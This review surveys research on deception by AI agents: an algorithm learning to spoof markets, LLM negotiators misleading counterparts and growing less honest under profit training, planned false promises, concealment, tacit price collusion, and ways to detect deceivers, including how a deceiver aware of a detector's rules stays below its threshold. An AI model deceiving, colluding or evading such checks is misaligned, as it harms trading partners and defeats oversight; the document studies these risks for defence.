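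*Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025) studies a learning algorithm that acts as a market maker, a trader that offers both to buy and to sell. None of the algorithm's actions is labelled as manipulation, but it may still learn to place a large buy order when it is trying to sell. The buy order makes demand look strong, which attracts buyers and makes its sell order more likely to trade. Under the best strategy, the market maker manipulates more often when it is more willing to risk holding a large stock of the security.

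García Arenas worked out when an algorithm that finds the best strategy will manipulate the market, and used Nasdaq data to show that those conditions hold in practice. The test didn't run such an algorithm on the exchange, so the result is evidence about what one would learn. In an extension of the model, two learning market makers could learn to coordinate their manipulation.

The legal definition of spoofing depends on intent, which is hard to establish when nobody told the algorithm to mislead anyone. An investigator could apply the behavioural test from Ward and colleagues by running the algorithm in a simulated market where demand already looks strong. If the algorithm no longer places the large buy order, its reason for placing the order was to make demand look strong.

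## Language-model agents that bargain with unequal information

Trading algorithms mislead each other through prices and orders. Agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, also negotiate in ordinary language, so they can bluff, make promises or keep quiet. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart already uses such agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. No simple formula describes how these agents choose, so researchers have to run experiments to learn how they use information that the other side lacks.

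### A supplier that learns its customer's limit

In one experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, two language-model agents bargain over a product. The supplier knows its cost, and the purchaser knows the most it can pay. They take turns naming prices, starting with the supplier, for up to ten rounds. If they name the same price, they trade at that price. Otherwise, the negotiation fails.

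The researchers used two sets of numbers. In block A the supplier's cost is 40 and the purchaser's limit is 120. In block B the figures are 70 and 150, so there is always 80 to divide. The purchaser's disadvantage is

I = (p − c) / (m − c)

where p is the agreed price. This index is the supplier's share of the 80, so 0.5 means an equal split and a higher figure is worse for the purchaser. Within each block, four conditions give the supplier increasing amounts of information.

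| Condition | What the supplier knows about the purchaser | Index in block A | Index in block B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | Baseline | Baseline |
| Weak | A vague hint that it is in a hurry | Slightly below baseline | Above baseline |
| Moderate | It is in a hurry and has no other supplier | At most 0.56 | None, because trade collapsed |
| High | All of this, plus its exact limit | 0.56 | 0.68 |

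An index of 0.68 corresponds to a price of 124.40, which gives the supplier 54.40 and the purchaser 25.60. In block A, an index of 0.56 corresponds to a price of 84.80, not far above the equal-split price of 80. A supplier that knows the purchaser's limit could try to hold out for nearly all of the combined gain of 80, so even the best-informed suppliers took much less than they might have.

The evidence for these differences is weak because the researchers ran only three negotiations per condition. If every negotiation had a 30% chance of failing whatever the supplier knew, there would still be a 20% chance that at least one of the eight conditions produced no deals. According to a caption in the paper, the data also don't establish which group of raw results belongs to which condition.

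The purchaser's situation may have varied too. According to the paper, only the supplier's knowledge changed, but the appendix describes a purchaser with a tight deadline that it knows about. If the control purchaser had no deadline, part of the rise in the index could come from the purchaser's weaker position rather than the supplier's better information.

### Why knowing a little can stop a trade

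According to the appendix, a supplier in the moderate condition opens with a very high price and concedes little, because it knows the purchaser has no alternative. The purchaser's only workable reply is to pretend to have one. If the supplier in block B holds out for 160, they don't trade, because the purchaser can't pay more than 150. Any price between 70 and 150 would have benefited both. A supplier that knows the exact limit can avoid this mistake by asking for 149.

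This explanation fits the result, but the paper reports the collapse only in block B. Block A had the same information and the same 80 to divide, so moderate knowledge does not always prevent a deal. The rule that both agents must name exactly the same price may also have made failure more likely than in a real negotiation, where a buyer can accept an offer.

The index covers only deals below the purchaser's limit, so it doesn't capture the harm from failed negotiations and leaves out deals at or above the limit, which would be the worst for the purchaser. A fuller measure would multiply the purchaser's gain from a deal by the chance of reaching one. A purchaser that gets an equal split but reaches a deal only half the time averages 20, less than the 25.60 it would get from a guaranteed deal at 0.68.

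### Hard bargaining and false statements

A supplier that asks for 149 and refuses to go lower is using a private fact to bargain harder, without necessarily causing any false belief. If it falsely tells the purchaser that the product costs 130 to make, and the purchaser pays more because it believes this, the supplier has deceived the purchaser. The final price could be the same in both cases. The experiment measured only the price, so it shows that suppliers can exploit an information advantage, but not that they lied. The purchaser may even have lied more than the supplier, since bluffing was the purchaser's best option in the moderate condition.

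The same paper measured false statements in its map experiment, in which one agent reported the values of cells to another. False reports appeared in all eight trials, at rates from 37.5% to 75%. The most common ones swapped a 2 for a 1 or a 1 for a 2, a change small enough to look plausible. But the agents were not negotiating a price, so the result doesn't show whether lying helps an agent bargain.

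In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) measured prices and honesty. Their buyer and seller negotiate over cheap goods such as rice or soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Depending on the setup, both agents, only one, or neither knows the other's price limit. An agent that doesn't know the other's limit still knows the range it falls in.

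Five models each played 320 negotiations, with the same model on both sides. GPT-5.2 rated the informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 means it lied outright, 1 means it made misleading but technically true claims, 2 means it withheld information, and 4 means it was fully helpful even against its own interest. The table shows the two conditions in which only one side knew both limits.

| Model | Informed seller's share of the gains | Informed buyer's share of the gains | Informed seller's honesty | Informed buyer's honesty |
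|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7% | 31.8% | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 35.1% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 36.9% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 33.4% | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.7% | 34.5% | 1.25 | 1.23 |

The informed agent was usually misleading, yet it always got the smaller share. Game theory predicts instead that the informed agent can take most of the gains. When both agents knew each other's limits, each got roughly half.

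The informed agent seems to lose because it concedes to the other agent's extreme opening offer. Suppose a rice seller will accept as little as 1.50 and knows that the buyer will pay at most 2.50, so it has no reason to ask for more. The buyer knows only that the seller's limit is between 1.20 and 2.10, so it may open at 1.20, which is below what the seller can accept. If the seller opens at 2.50 and both concede at the same rate, they meet at 1.85, and the seller gets 35% of the gains. One passage in the paper instead attributes the loss to concessions by trusting, uninformed agents, but this contradicts the paper's results, in which the uninformed agents do better.

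These results show that an agent can be dishonest without profiting from it. The misleading claims may still have helped, because an honest agent in the same position might have got even less. The honesty scores also depend on a judge that was one of the five models.

An informed seller in this experiment knew about as much as the supplier in the high condition of the earlier one, but it took 28–42% of the gains instead of 56% or 68%. The earlier supplier could have bargained harder because it spoke first or because it knew that its customer was desperate. The gap could also be partly chance, since the earlier experiment had so few runs. An information advantage therefore does not reliably get these agents a better price.

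### What training for profit does

A company that uses bargaining agents would probably train them to get better prices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for its share of the gains.

Training only the buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the total gains available and reduced the buyer's honesty score by 0.35. Training only the seller raised the price by 35% or 47% of the gains, depending on the training method, and reduced the seller's honesty score by up to 0.72. With the second method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money by trading.

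One model learned to play both buyer and seller against itself, with no reward for lying in any of the runs. Prices moved in the seller's favour, fewer negotiations succeeded, and the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available gains.

The trained agents' lower honesty scores may partly reflect tougher bargaining rather than more lying, because the judge saw the offers as well as the messages. In the paper's example, the messages are as bland after training as before, and only the offers are more aggressive.

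### Vague talk in *Among Us*

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* looks at what agents say when their role requires them to mislead others. In *Among Us*, most players are crewmates with tasks to complete, and a few are impostors who secretly kill crewmates. Players meet to discuss whom they suspect, then vote on whether to eject someone. Crewmates win by completing their tasks or ejecting every impostor, and impostors win once there are as many of them as crewmates.

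The researchers ran 1,100 text-based games with four to eight players, each an instance of Llama 3.2. They used another model, Gemini, to sort deceptive remarks into three forms.

- **Falsification** is a false statement, such as claiming to have been in another room during a killing.
- **Concealment** is leaving out a relevant fact.
- **Equivocation** is a vague or noncommittal answer that misleads without being false, such as claiming to have been nearby but not to have seen much.

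To check the labels, two people coded 50 remarks. They agreed with each other on 73%, and Gemini's labels matched the human labels on 86%.

Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive remarks, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The rest were missing or impossible to classify. The impostors seem reluctant to lie, and the paper suggests that training models to be truthful and safe steers them towards ambiguity. But crewmates, who have no secret role to protect, also equivocated, so some of the remarks counted as deception may just be vague talk from a weak model.

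No form of deception had a significant link to winning. An extra vague remark left the odds of winning unchanged, and false statements were associated with slightly lower odds, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The number of impostors and the number of ejections mattered far more. Impostors won most games, but the study found no evidence that they won by talking well.

Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which the paper interprets as a response to growing suspicion. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more remarks of every kind, which may explain part of the link.

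The supplier experiment measured who gained but didn't check what the agents said. The *Among Us* study classified the agents' statements but couldn't show that they made anyone believe something false. Miceli-Barone and colleagues come closest to filling both gaps, since they recorded the price and rated how readily the uninformed agent trusted what it heard. Those ratings averaged between 2.25 and 2.69 on a scale where 2 is neutral and 4 is complete trust.

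### Broken promises and silence

A promise is easier to check than a vague remark because the agent later keeps or breaks it. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game in which agents announce what they will do next turn, including whether they will attack anyone. 44% of announcements were false when the rules did not permit lying, and 65% were false when they did. Most of the increase came from agents naming one target and attacking another, which rose from 17% to 34% of announcements.

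These rates may overstate deliberate lying because the method also counts an agent as a liar if it meant to keep the peace but later changed its mind.

*The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, separates planned deception from promises broken after a change of mind. In one set of repeated games, each agent makes a private plan, announces an action to the others, and then acts. If an agent plans to take all the water, promises to share it and then takes it, the promise was false from the start. An agent that planned to share but later changed its mind broke a promise without planning to deceive anyone.

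Most of the deception in these repeated games was planned. Shi also tested nine leading models in one-shot games, where agents broke promises too, but their written reasoning usually showed no awareness of doing so. Repetition may not explain this difference, because models in the repeated games were also asked for a private plan before each announcement, which could itself have encouraged them to plan their lies.

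In Shi's third setting, a simulation, agents gather resources and talk freely, and their goals come from a story instead of a table of payoffs. Deception depended more on how scarce resources were than on whether the agents' goals conflicted, and it was concentrated in private messages. When agents planned to deceive, they did so by not mentioning something they had found.

Checking only the messages will miss deception by omission. If an agent finds a store of food and tells nobody, there is no false message to detect. Shi could identify such omissions because the simulation logged each agent's discoveries. The *Among Us* study classified only what agents said, so its 0.7% figure for concealment may leave out most of what the impostors hid.

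Shi also found that mixing different models created new ways for one agent to exploit another, and that having more information did not protect an agent from being exploited. How much agents said they trusted each other was a poor predictor of how they fared.

### How much carries over to current models

Developers have released stronger models since these experiments. The *Among Us* result is the least likely to apply to them, because it came from Llama 3.2, which dates from 2024. Other experiments in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are also well behind current models. The work by Miceli-Barone and colleagues is a better guide, and it gives no reason to expect newer models to be more honest. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.2 overall, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

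Liang and Xu provide the broadest comparison between weaker and stronger models. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knows how much demand to expect but the seller doesn't, and they must agree on a quantity and a payment.

| | Weakest models | Middle tier | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of negotiations ending in a contract that loses money for one side | 19.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

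Stronger models stopped accepting contracts that no informed party should sign. An agent that can check its own profit is harder to persuade to accept a losing deal, though it may still get a poor share of the gains.

The split of the gains depended heavily on which company made the model. When a model negotiated against a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The buyer had the private information in every case, so that information alone did not determine who did better. When Alibaba's strongest model sold to other companies' models, it got only 27% of the gains.

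The agents' instructions mattered even more. Each agent's prompt gave a figure for the cost of delay, and both sides knew both figures. These figures accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents divided the gains. The model's capability, the buyer's private information and who made the first offer together accounted for the other 10%. At least in this game, a firm could therefore change its bargaining results more by rewriting the prompt than by giving its agent a private fact.

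Liang and Xu also describe two tests that are closer to a real market. In Project Deal, employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, let Claude agents buy and sell their personal belongings without a human approving each step. The more capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones. In an open competition, 286 people wrote instructions for agents that held 182,812 negotiations, and the instructions strongly affected the results.

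Liang and Xu's results suggest that a more capable agent does not always do better. Replacing the buyer GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5 mini lowered the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%, but differences between companies could outweigh the stronger model's advantage. Their main results come from agents without the approval rules and human checks that firms normally add, so real purchasing systems may behave differently.

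### What short experiments leave out

A lie has no later consequences for the liar if the two agents never meet again. The agents tested by Miceli-Barone and colleagues remembered nothing from earlier negotiations, so they had no reputation to protect.

Suppose a supplier earns 40 per trade if it is honest and 54.40 if it lies. After each trade, there is a 90% chance that the purchaser will need another, but it never returns if it discovers a lie. Honesty is then worth an average of 40 / (1 − 0.9) = 400 over the whole relationship. If the purchaser discovers each lie with probability q, lying every time is worth

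54.40 / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − q))

This is 286 if q is 10% and 499 if q is 1%. The break-even value of q is 4%, so even a small risk of discovery can make honesty the better policy. A one-shot experiment leaves out this risk and may overstate how much agents would lie to regular customers.

In practice, however, a deceptive supplier may face little risk. *Among Us* reveals whether an ejected player was an impostor, but a purchaser may never learn what a product cost its supplier to make. The purchaser's records would show only a price below its own limit, which looks like a successful deal. A supplier that can return under a new name would also have less to fear from discovery.

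Repeated play has not made agents honest in the experiments so far. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, the rate of false announcements stayed largely the same when agents could remember their neighbours, and the agents in Shi's repeated games planned false promises. These agents may have been poor at using what they remembered, or the games may have been too short for a bad reputation to matter.

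In another test from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, three sellers with a cost of 10 set prices for ten rounds and could send each other messages. Nobody told them to cooperate. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five with added advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when the agents also had a patient, reward-seeking personality. In one run, the sellers agreed on a price of 15 in the first round and kept it to the end.

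Ten rounds are too few to show whether such an agreement would survive the arrival of a new seller, or whether buyers would find a way around it. A firm that kept getting bad prices could also rewrite its agent's instructions, switch to another company's model or stop using agents for that kind of purchase. None of these experiments lets the agents' owners respond this way over a long series of trades, so they can't show where prices would settle in a market of language-model agents.

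## Victims that allow for being deceived

A purchaser that never learns its supplier's costs can still notice when the supplier's bargaining doesn't fit any of its models of suppliers. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to build a defence for agents that can't work out how they are being misled.

### Why the victim can't model its deceiver

Alon and colleagues rank agents by depth of mentalising, which is how many layers of other agents' reasoning they can simulate.

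- An agent at depth −1 only reacts to what others do.
- An agent at depth 0 assumes that the other agent is at depth −1 and works out which kind of reactive agent it is.
- An agent at depth 1 assumes that the other is at depth 0. It simulates what that agent believes and how each possible action would change those beliefs.

A depth-0 victim has a list of simple opponents. A depth-1 deceiver plans by running a copy of the victim, including that list. To add this deceiver to its list, the victim would need a model of the deceiver that contains the victim's own list, which would now have to contain the deceiver, and so on forever. The victim could instead add a deceiver that simulates its old, shorter list. That would make the victim a deeper reasoner, but its new list would still not include a deceiver that simulates the new list.

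The warehouse intruder did not have this problem, because its model already included slow robots that bluff.

One response is to reason more deeply. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to ask what each player wants them to believe, and why. The game is Avalon, in which two of five players secretly sabotage the group. On 25 new games, the best detector, built on the small model Qwen3-8B, beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro and matched Claude Opus 5.5. Training also improved detection in 20 games played by humans. But every training game had exactly two saboteurs, so the models never trained on a group in which everyone was honest.

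Deeper reasoning also takes more computation, and a deceiver can respond by reasoning more deeply too. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) stops at beliefs about beliefs, citing earlier evidence that further levels add little.

### A sender that pretends to be random

The main test is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. They split the money that way if the receiver accepts, and both get nothing if it refuses.

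The depth-0 receiver knows of three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two subtract a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5 from whatever they keep, so they gain only from offers below 0.9 or 0.5, respectively. These threshold senders start low and raise their offers after a refusal, so the receiver refuses early offers to get higher ones. Refusing a random sender doesn't raise its later offers, so the receiver accepts whatever that sender offers.

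A depth-1 sender exploits this by making a generous first offer. Threshold senders rarely do that, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The depth-1 sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting. A random sender is equally likely to make any of the 11 possible offers, so an offer of 0.5 followed by eleven of 0.1 is just as likely as any other sequence. A receiver using Bayes' rule therefore has no reason to consider this behavior unusual for a random sender.

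On average, deceivers with the lower threshold kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and those with the higher threshold kept 70% more. The receiver got about 0.1 per round.

### Two tests for an unknown opponent

The defence adds two tests, which the receiver applies to every type on its list after each round. For each type, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of play and compares them with the actual play.

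In the first test, the receiver checks for patterns by compressing the sequence of offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress more than varied ones, so a long run of identical offers stands out. The sequence fails if it compresses much more or much less than the simulated sequences.

The second test compares the receiver's total earnings with the simulated totals. A setting called ω determines how unusual the total may be. At ω = 0.1, the total must fall within the middle 80% of simulated totals, and at ω = 0.3, within the middle 40%. The paper sometimes describes a small ω as stricter, but in its algorithm a larger ω is stricter. A similar setting, δ, controls the pattern test.

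Suppose the deceiver offers 0.5, then 0.1 twice, and the receiver accepts each time, earning 0.7 in total. With a random sender, the receiver would earn 0.7 or less only 9% of the time, so the random type fails the earnings test at ω = 0.1 in the third round.

If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. When no types are left, the receiver concludes that it can't model its opponent. It doesn't need to know the opponent's goal or plan to reach this conclusion.

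### What the victim does after an alarm

In the ultimatum game, the receiver refuses every offer after its alarm goes off. This costs the receiver money too, but the deceiver simulates the receiver and can predict the refusals, so the threat works before the receiver carries it out. Deceivers in the experiment varied their offers and made more generous ones to delay the alarm.

Refusing everything makes little sense when one side's loss is the other's gain, so in such games Alon and colleagues have the victim choose the action with the best worst-case result. They test this policy in a second game, where chance picks one of two payoff tables and only the row player may know which. The tables list the row player's payoffs, and the column player loses the same amount.

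| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

When table 1 applies, an honest row player chooses the top row. A depth-0 column player infers the table from this and chooses Middle, so both get 0. A depth-1 row player opens with the bottom row instead. The column player infers table 2, chooses Left and loses 4. The average gap between the players was 7 points.

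A depth-2 column player recognises this bluff and chooses Right, which earns it 2 while the row player is on the bottom row. The row player can't model this opponent. With the defence, it notices that the column player's choices don't fit its model and switches to the top row, where it can't get less than 0. The column player's best response is then Middle, and both get 0.

This test therefore protects a deceiver that a deeper reasoner has outwitted. The deceiver can guarantee itself a payoff of 0 because it knows which table applies. An uninformed column player could only guarantee losing no more than 2 per round.

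An alarm does not always show which response is best. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) studies pursuers that don't know how deeply an evader reasons. Pursuers trained to maximise their reward did better than those trained to identify the evader's level and use the matching response. For example, suppose one response scores 10 against an evader that reasons simply and 0 against one that reasons deeply, while another scores 8 against either. If there is a 60% chance that the evader reasons simply, matching the likelier level scores 6 on average, but the safer response scores 8.

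A victim can also limit its trust from the start. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes agents that build a cautious model of their opponent from accumulated evidence, then check the resulting strategy before using it. The method applies to games small enough to solve exactly.

### Gains and losses

Alon and colleagues tested 25 combinations of δ and ω in the ultimatum game. With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

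A smaller gap does not mean that the receiver earns more.

| Sender | Receiver's average per round, no defence | Receiver's average per round, with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Genuinely random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at low settings, less at high ones |
| Deceiver, threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 at best, but less than half of the original at some settings |
| Deceiver, threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 only when both settings are 0.1 |

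At most settings, the deceiver with the higher threshold soon sets off the alarm, because it could avoid this only by making offers that lose it money. Both sides then earn very little. When δ and ω are both 0.3, the deceiver with the lower threshold sets off the alarm after six rounds, so the two sides lose the 6 units they could have shared in the remaining six rounds.

On these figures, the defence gains the receiver at most 0.1 per round against a deceiver and loses it about 0.1 per round with an honest partner. The receiver benefits overall only if at least half of its partners are deceivers, unless the threat also keeps some deceivers away.

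### False alarms

A genuinely random sender set off the alarm in almost every game at the highest settings but in fewer than half of games when both settings were 0.1.

The earnings test is one reason. At ω = 0.1, a random sender has about a 20% chance of falling outside the permitted range in any one round. The receiver repeats the test 12 times and never reinstates a type it has ruled out, so the chance that it wrongly rules out a random sender grows with each round.

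Statisticians have tests that avoid this problem. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole game, however long it lasts. Their test works like a series of bets that an agent could do better by switching to another action. The stake starts at 1, and each round multiplies it by

1 − λ × (payoff received − payoff the other action would have given)

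where payoffs run from 0 to 1 and λ sets the size of the bet. If switching would not help on average, the stake can't be expected to grow. With two players who have two actions each, raising the alarm when any stake reaches 80 keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm to at most 5%.

A victim can apply the test to its own play. If another action would have earned it 0.2 more in every round, a bet with λ = 0.2 grows by 4% per round and reaches 80 after 112 rounds. If the difference is 0.1 and λ = 0.1, reaching 80 takes about 440 rounds. In general, halving the harm makes detection take about four times as long. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested whether an agent was keeping to a known strategy in simulated football and predator–prey games.

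A reliable test also limits how much honest players lose from permanent punishment. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who agree to cooperate but punish each other forever once a test detects cheating. If the chance of ever punishing an honest group is at most 5%, honest players keep at least 95% of their agreed payoff. By contrast, the receiver in the ultimatum game lost about 20% because of the random sender, even at low settings.

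This guarantee covers only cheats who deviate in the same way throughout. A second version tests separate blocks of rounds and deters cheats who vary their behaviour, but has no lifetime limit on wrongful punishment. Both versions need an agreed standard of behaviour to test against, and agents with hidden goals may not have agreed to one.

### Deceivers that stay below the threshold

Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows exactly how both tests work. It can therefore calculate how much it can take without setting off the alarm.

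A random sender gives away an average of 6 units over 12 rounds. At ω = 0.1, the lower limit is about 4.6 units, so a deceiver that passes the pattern test can hold back 1.4 units, or 23%, unnoticed. This share shrinks in longer games because random variation averages out. Over 1,200 rounds, the deceiver could hold back only about 14 of 600 units, or 2%.

A deceiver that perfectly imitates an honest type would set off the alarm only as often as that type does, because the tests can't distinguish the two. But it would gain little if the victim already responds well to that type.

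Deception is harder to detect if it also shapes what the victim expects. A vehicle that learned from rigged trials expects route B to take 20 minutes, so it sees nothing wrong when the trip takes 20 minutes. Tests that compare results with the victim's expectations work only if the deceiver can't influence those expectations.

Victims that allow for being deceived can also mistake harmless behaviour for deception, such as when an opponent reasons less deeply than expected, behaves erratically or is unusually generous. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the victim's yes-or-no judgement with a degree of confidence, which would let the victim respond more mildly to weak evidence.

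### Telling changes from claims

A victim can also plan around deception before it happens. *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios*, a short 2026 symposium paper by Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, proposes a map of which facts affect which others, called an adversarial causal decision network. For each fact, the map shows which agents can observe it, which can change it and which can only misrepresent it.

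One example is the party game Mafia, in which players have secret roles. Claiming to be the Detective may change how others vote, but it doesn't change the player's role. A planner that accounts for this works out which roles would have a reason to make the claim, instead of assuming that confident players are truthful. An innocent player might also make the claim falsely, to protect the real Detective.

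The difference matters on the road too. The first vehicle can safely ignore a false report of a jam on route A because the road is still clear, but it can't safely ignore extra cars sent onto the route, since they slow traffic there.

To choose a move, the planner searches through possible sequences of observations, changes and false claims by each agent. It follows three rules:

- A false claim leaves the fact unchanged, but anyone else who checks that fact sees the false value.
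- A real change makes earlier observations of anything it affects out of date, so the planner discards them.
- Opponents pursue their own goals, which may not include harming the planner.

Suppose the first vehicle no longer trusts the reports but can spend one minute checking a traffic camera. Its trips would average 13 minutes with the camera, compared with 14 if it took A every day. But if the second vehicle can also falsify the camera image, checking is useless and raises the average to 15.

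Fritzen and colleagues have not yet tested the method in experiments. The search grows exponentially with the number of turns, so six possible moves per turn give about 60 million sequences over ten turns. Fritzen and colleagues suggest looking only a few moves ahead, or using the method for broad decisions such as whether to bluff. The method also requires a correct model of each opponent's possible actions and goals, whereas the tests in the ultimatum game need only a model of honest behaviour.

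### Accidental and deliberate deception

*Deception and Deception Mitigation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Piazza, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of New Haven, sets out a general framework for describing, detecting and mitigating deception. It covers both learning and rule-based agents, and draws on game theory, information theory and machine learning security.

Piazza distinguishes agents that manipulate others for their own benefit from those whose deceptive behaviour emerges from badly specified goals or incomplete information. The right response depends on which kind of agent is involved. A robot with a faulty map may send the same false reports as a rival, but permanently cutting it off would lose a useful partner, whereas correcting the map would solve the problem.

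In a 2023 study summarised by Alon and colleagues, Piazza and others found that reasoning about a deceiver's intentions gives limited protection, and that deceivers do well against agents that never change their play, learn in a biased way or behave irrationally. They assumed that the victim could reason deeply enough to infer those intentions, an assumption absent from the ultimatum game.

### What to log and test

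A designer may be able to remove the opportunity for deception by choosing payoffs that make the game immune to it, hiding some information, or using a learning rule with low swap regret. Other defences work only if the system records the right information.

| What to log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| What each agent knew at each moment, and where it learned it | Silence and false reports, which messages alone may not show |
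| What each agent expected to earn, and what it earned | A partner that doesn't fit the agent's model |
| What its other actions would have earned, where this is known | Whether the agent keeps making a choice that serves someone else |
| Which opponent types it has ruled out, when and why | Whether an alarm came from one unlucky round or a lasting pattern |
| Which facts each agent can change, and which it can only report | Claims that need an independent check |

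The log should also cover early behaviour, before any harm occurs. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) considers a deceiver that doesn't know which learning rule its opponent uses. The deceiver can identify the rule by choosing actions to which learners with different rules would respond differently, and then exploit it. A run of low-payoff actions with no obvious purpose may be this kind of probing.

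Tests should start with honest partners and run for as long as the real interaction will, since false alarms accumulate. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of games produce a false alarm, a designer needs 59 games in a row without one. The mix of partners should also be realistic, because a defence that is worthwhile when half of them are deceivers can be a poor choice when 1% are.

The next opponent should be a deceiver that knows the detector's rules and has practised against them. The most useful result is how much it can take without being detected, because a detector may catch every crude deceiver and still miss this one. The tests should also include opponents that are unusually simple, erratic or generous, to show what else triggers the detector.

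Designers should test the protective policy separately, switching the alarm on by hand, to measure how much both sides lose and whether they can resume cooperation after a mistake. They should also check whether an outsider can trigger the alarm. For example, a supplier could gain a customer by feeding false data to a rival supplier's agent, if the customer's agent then refused to deal with that rival again.
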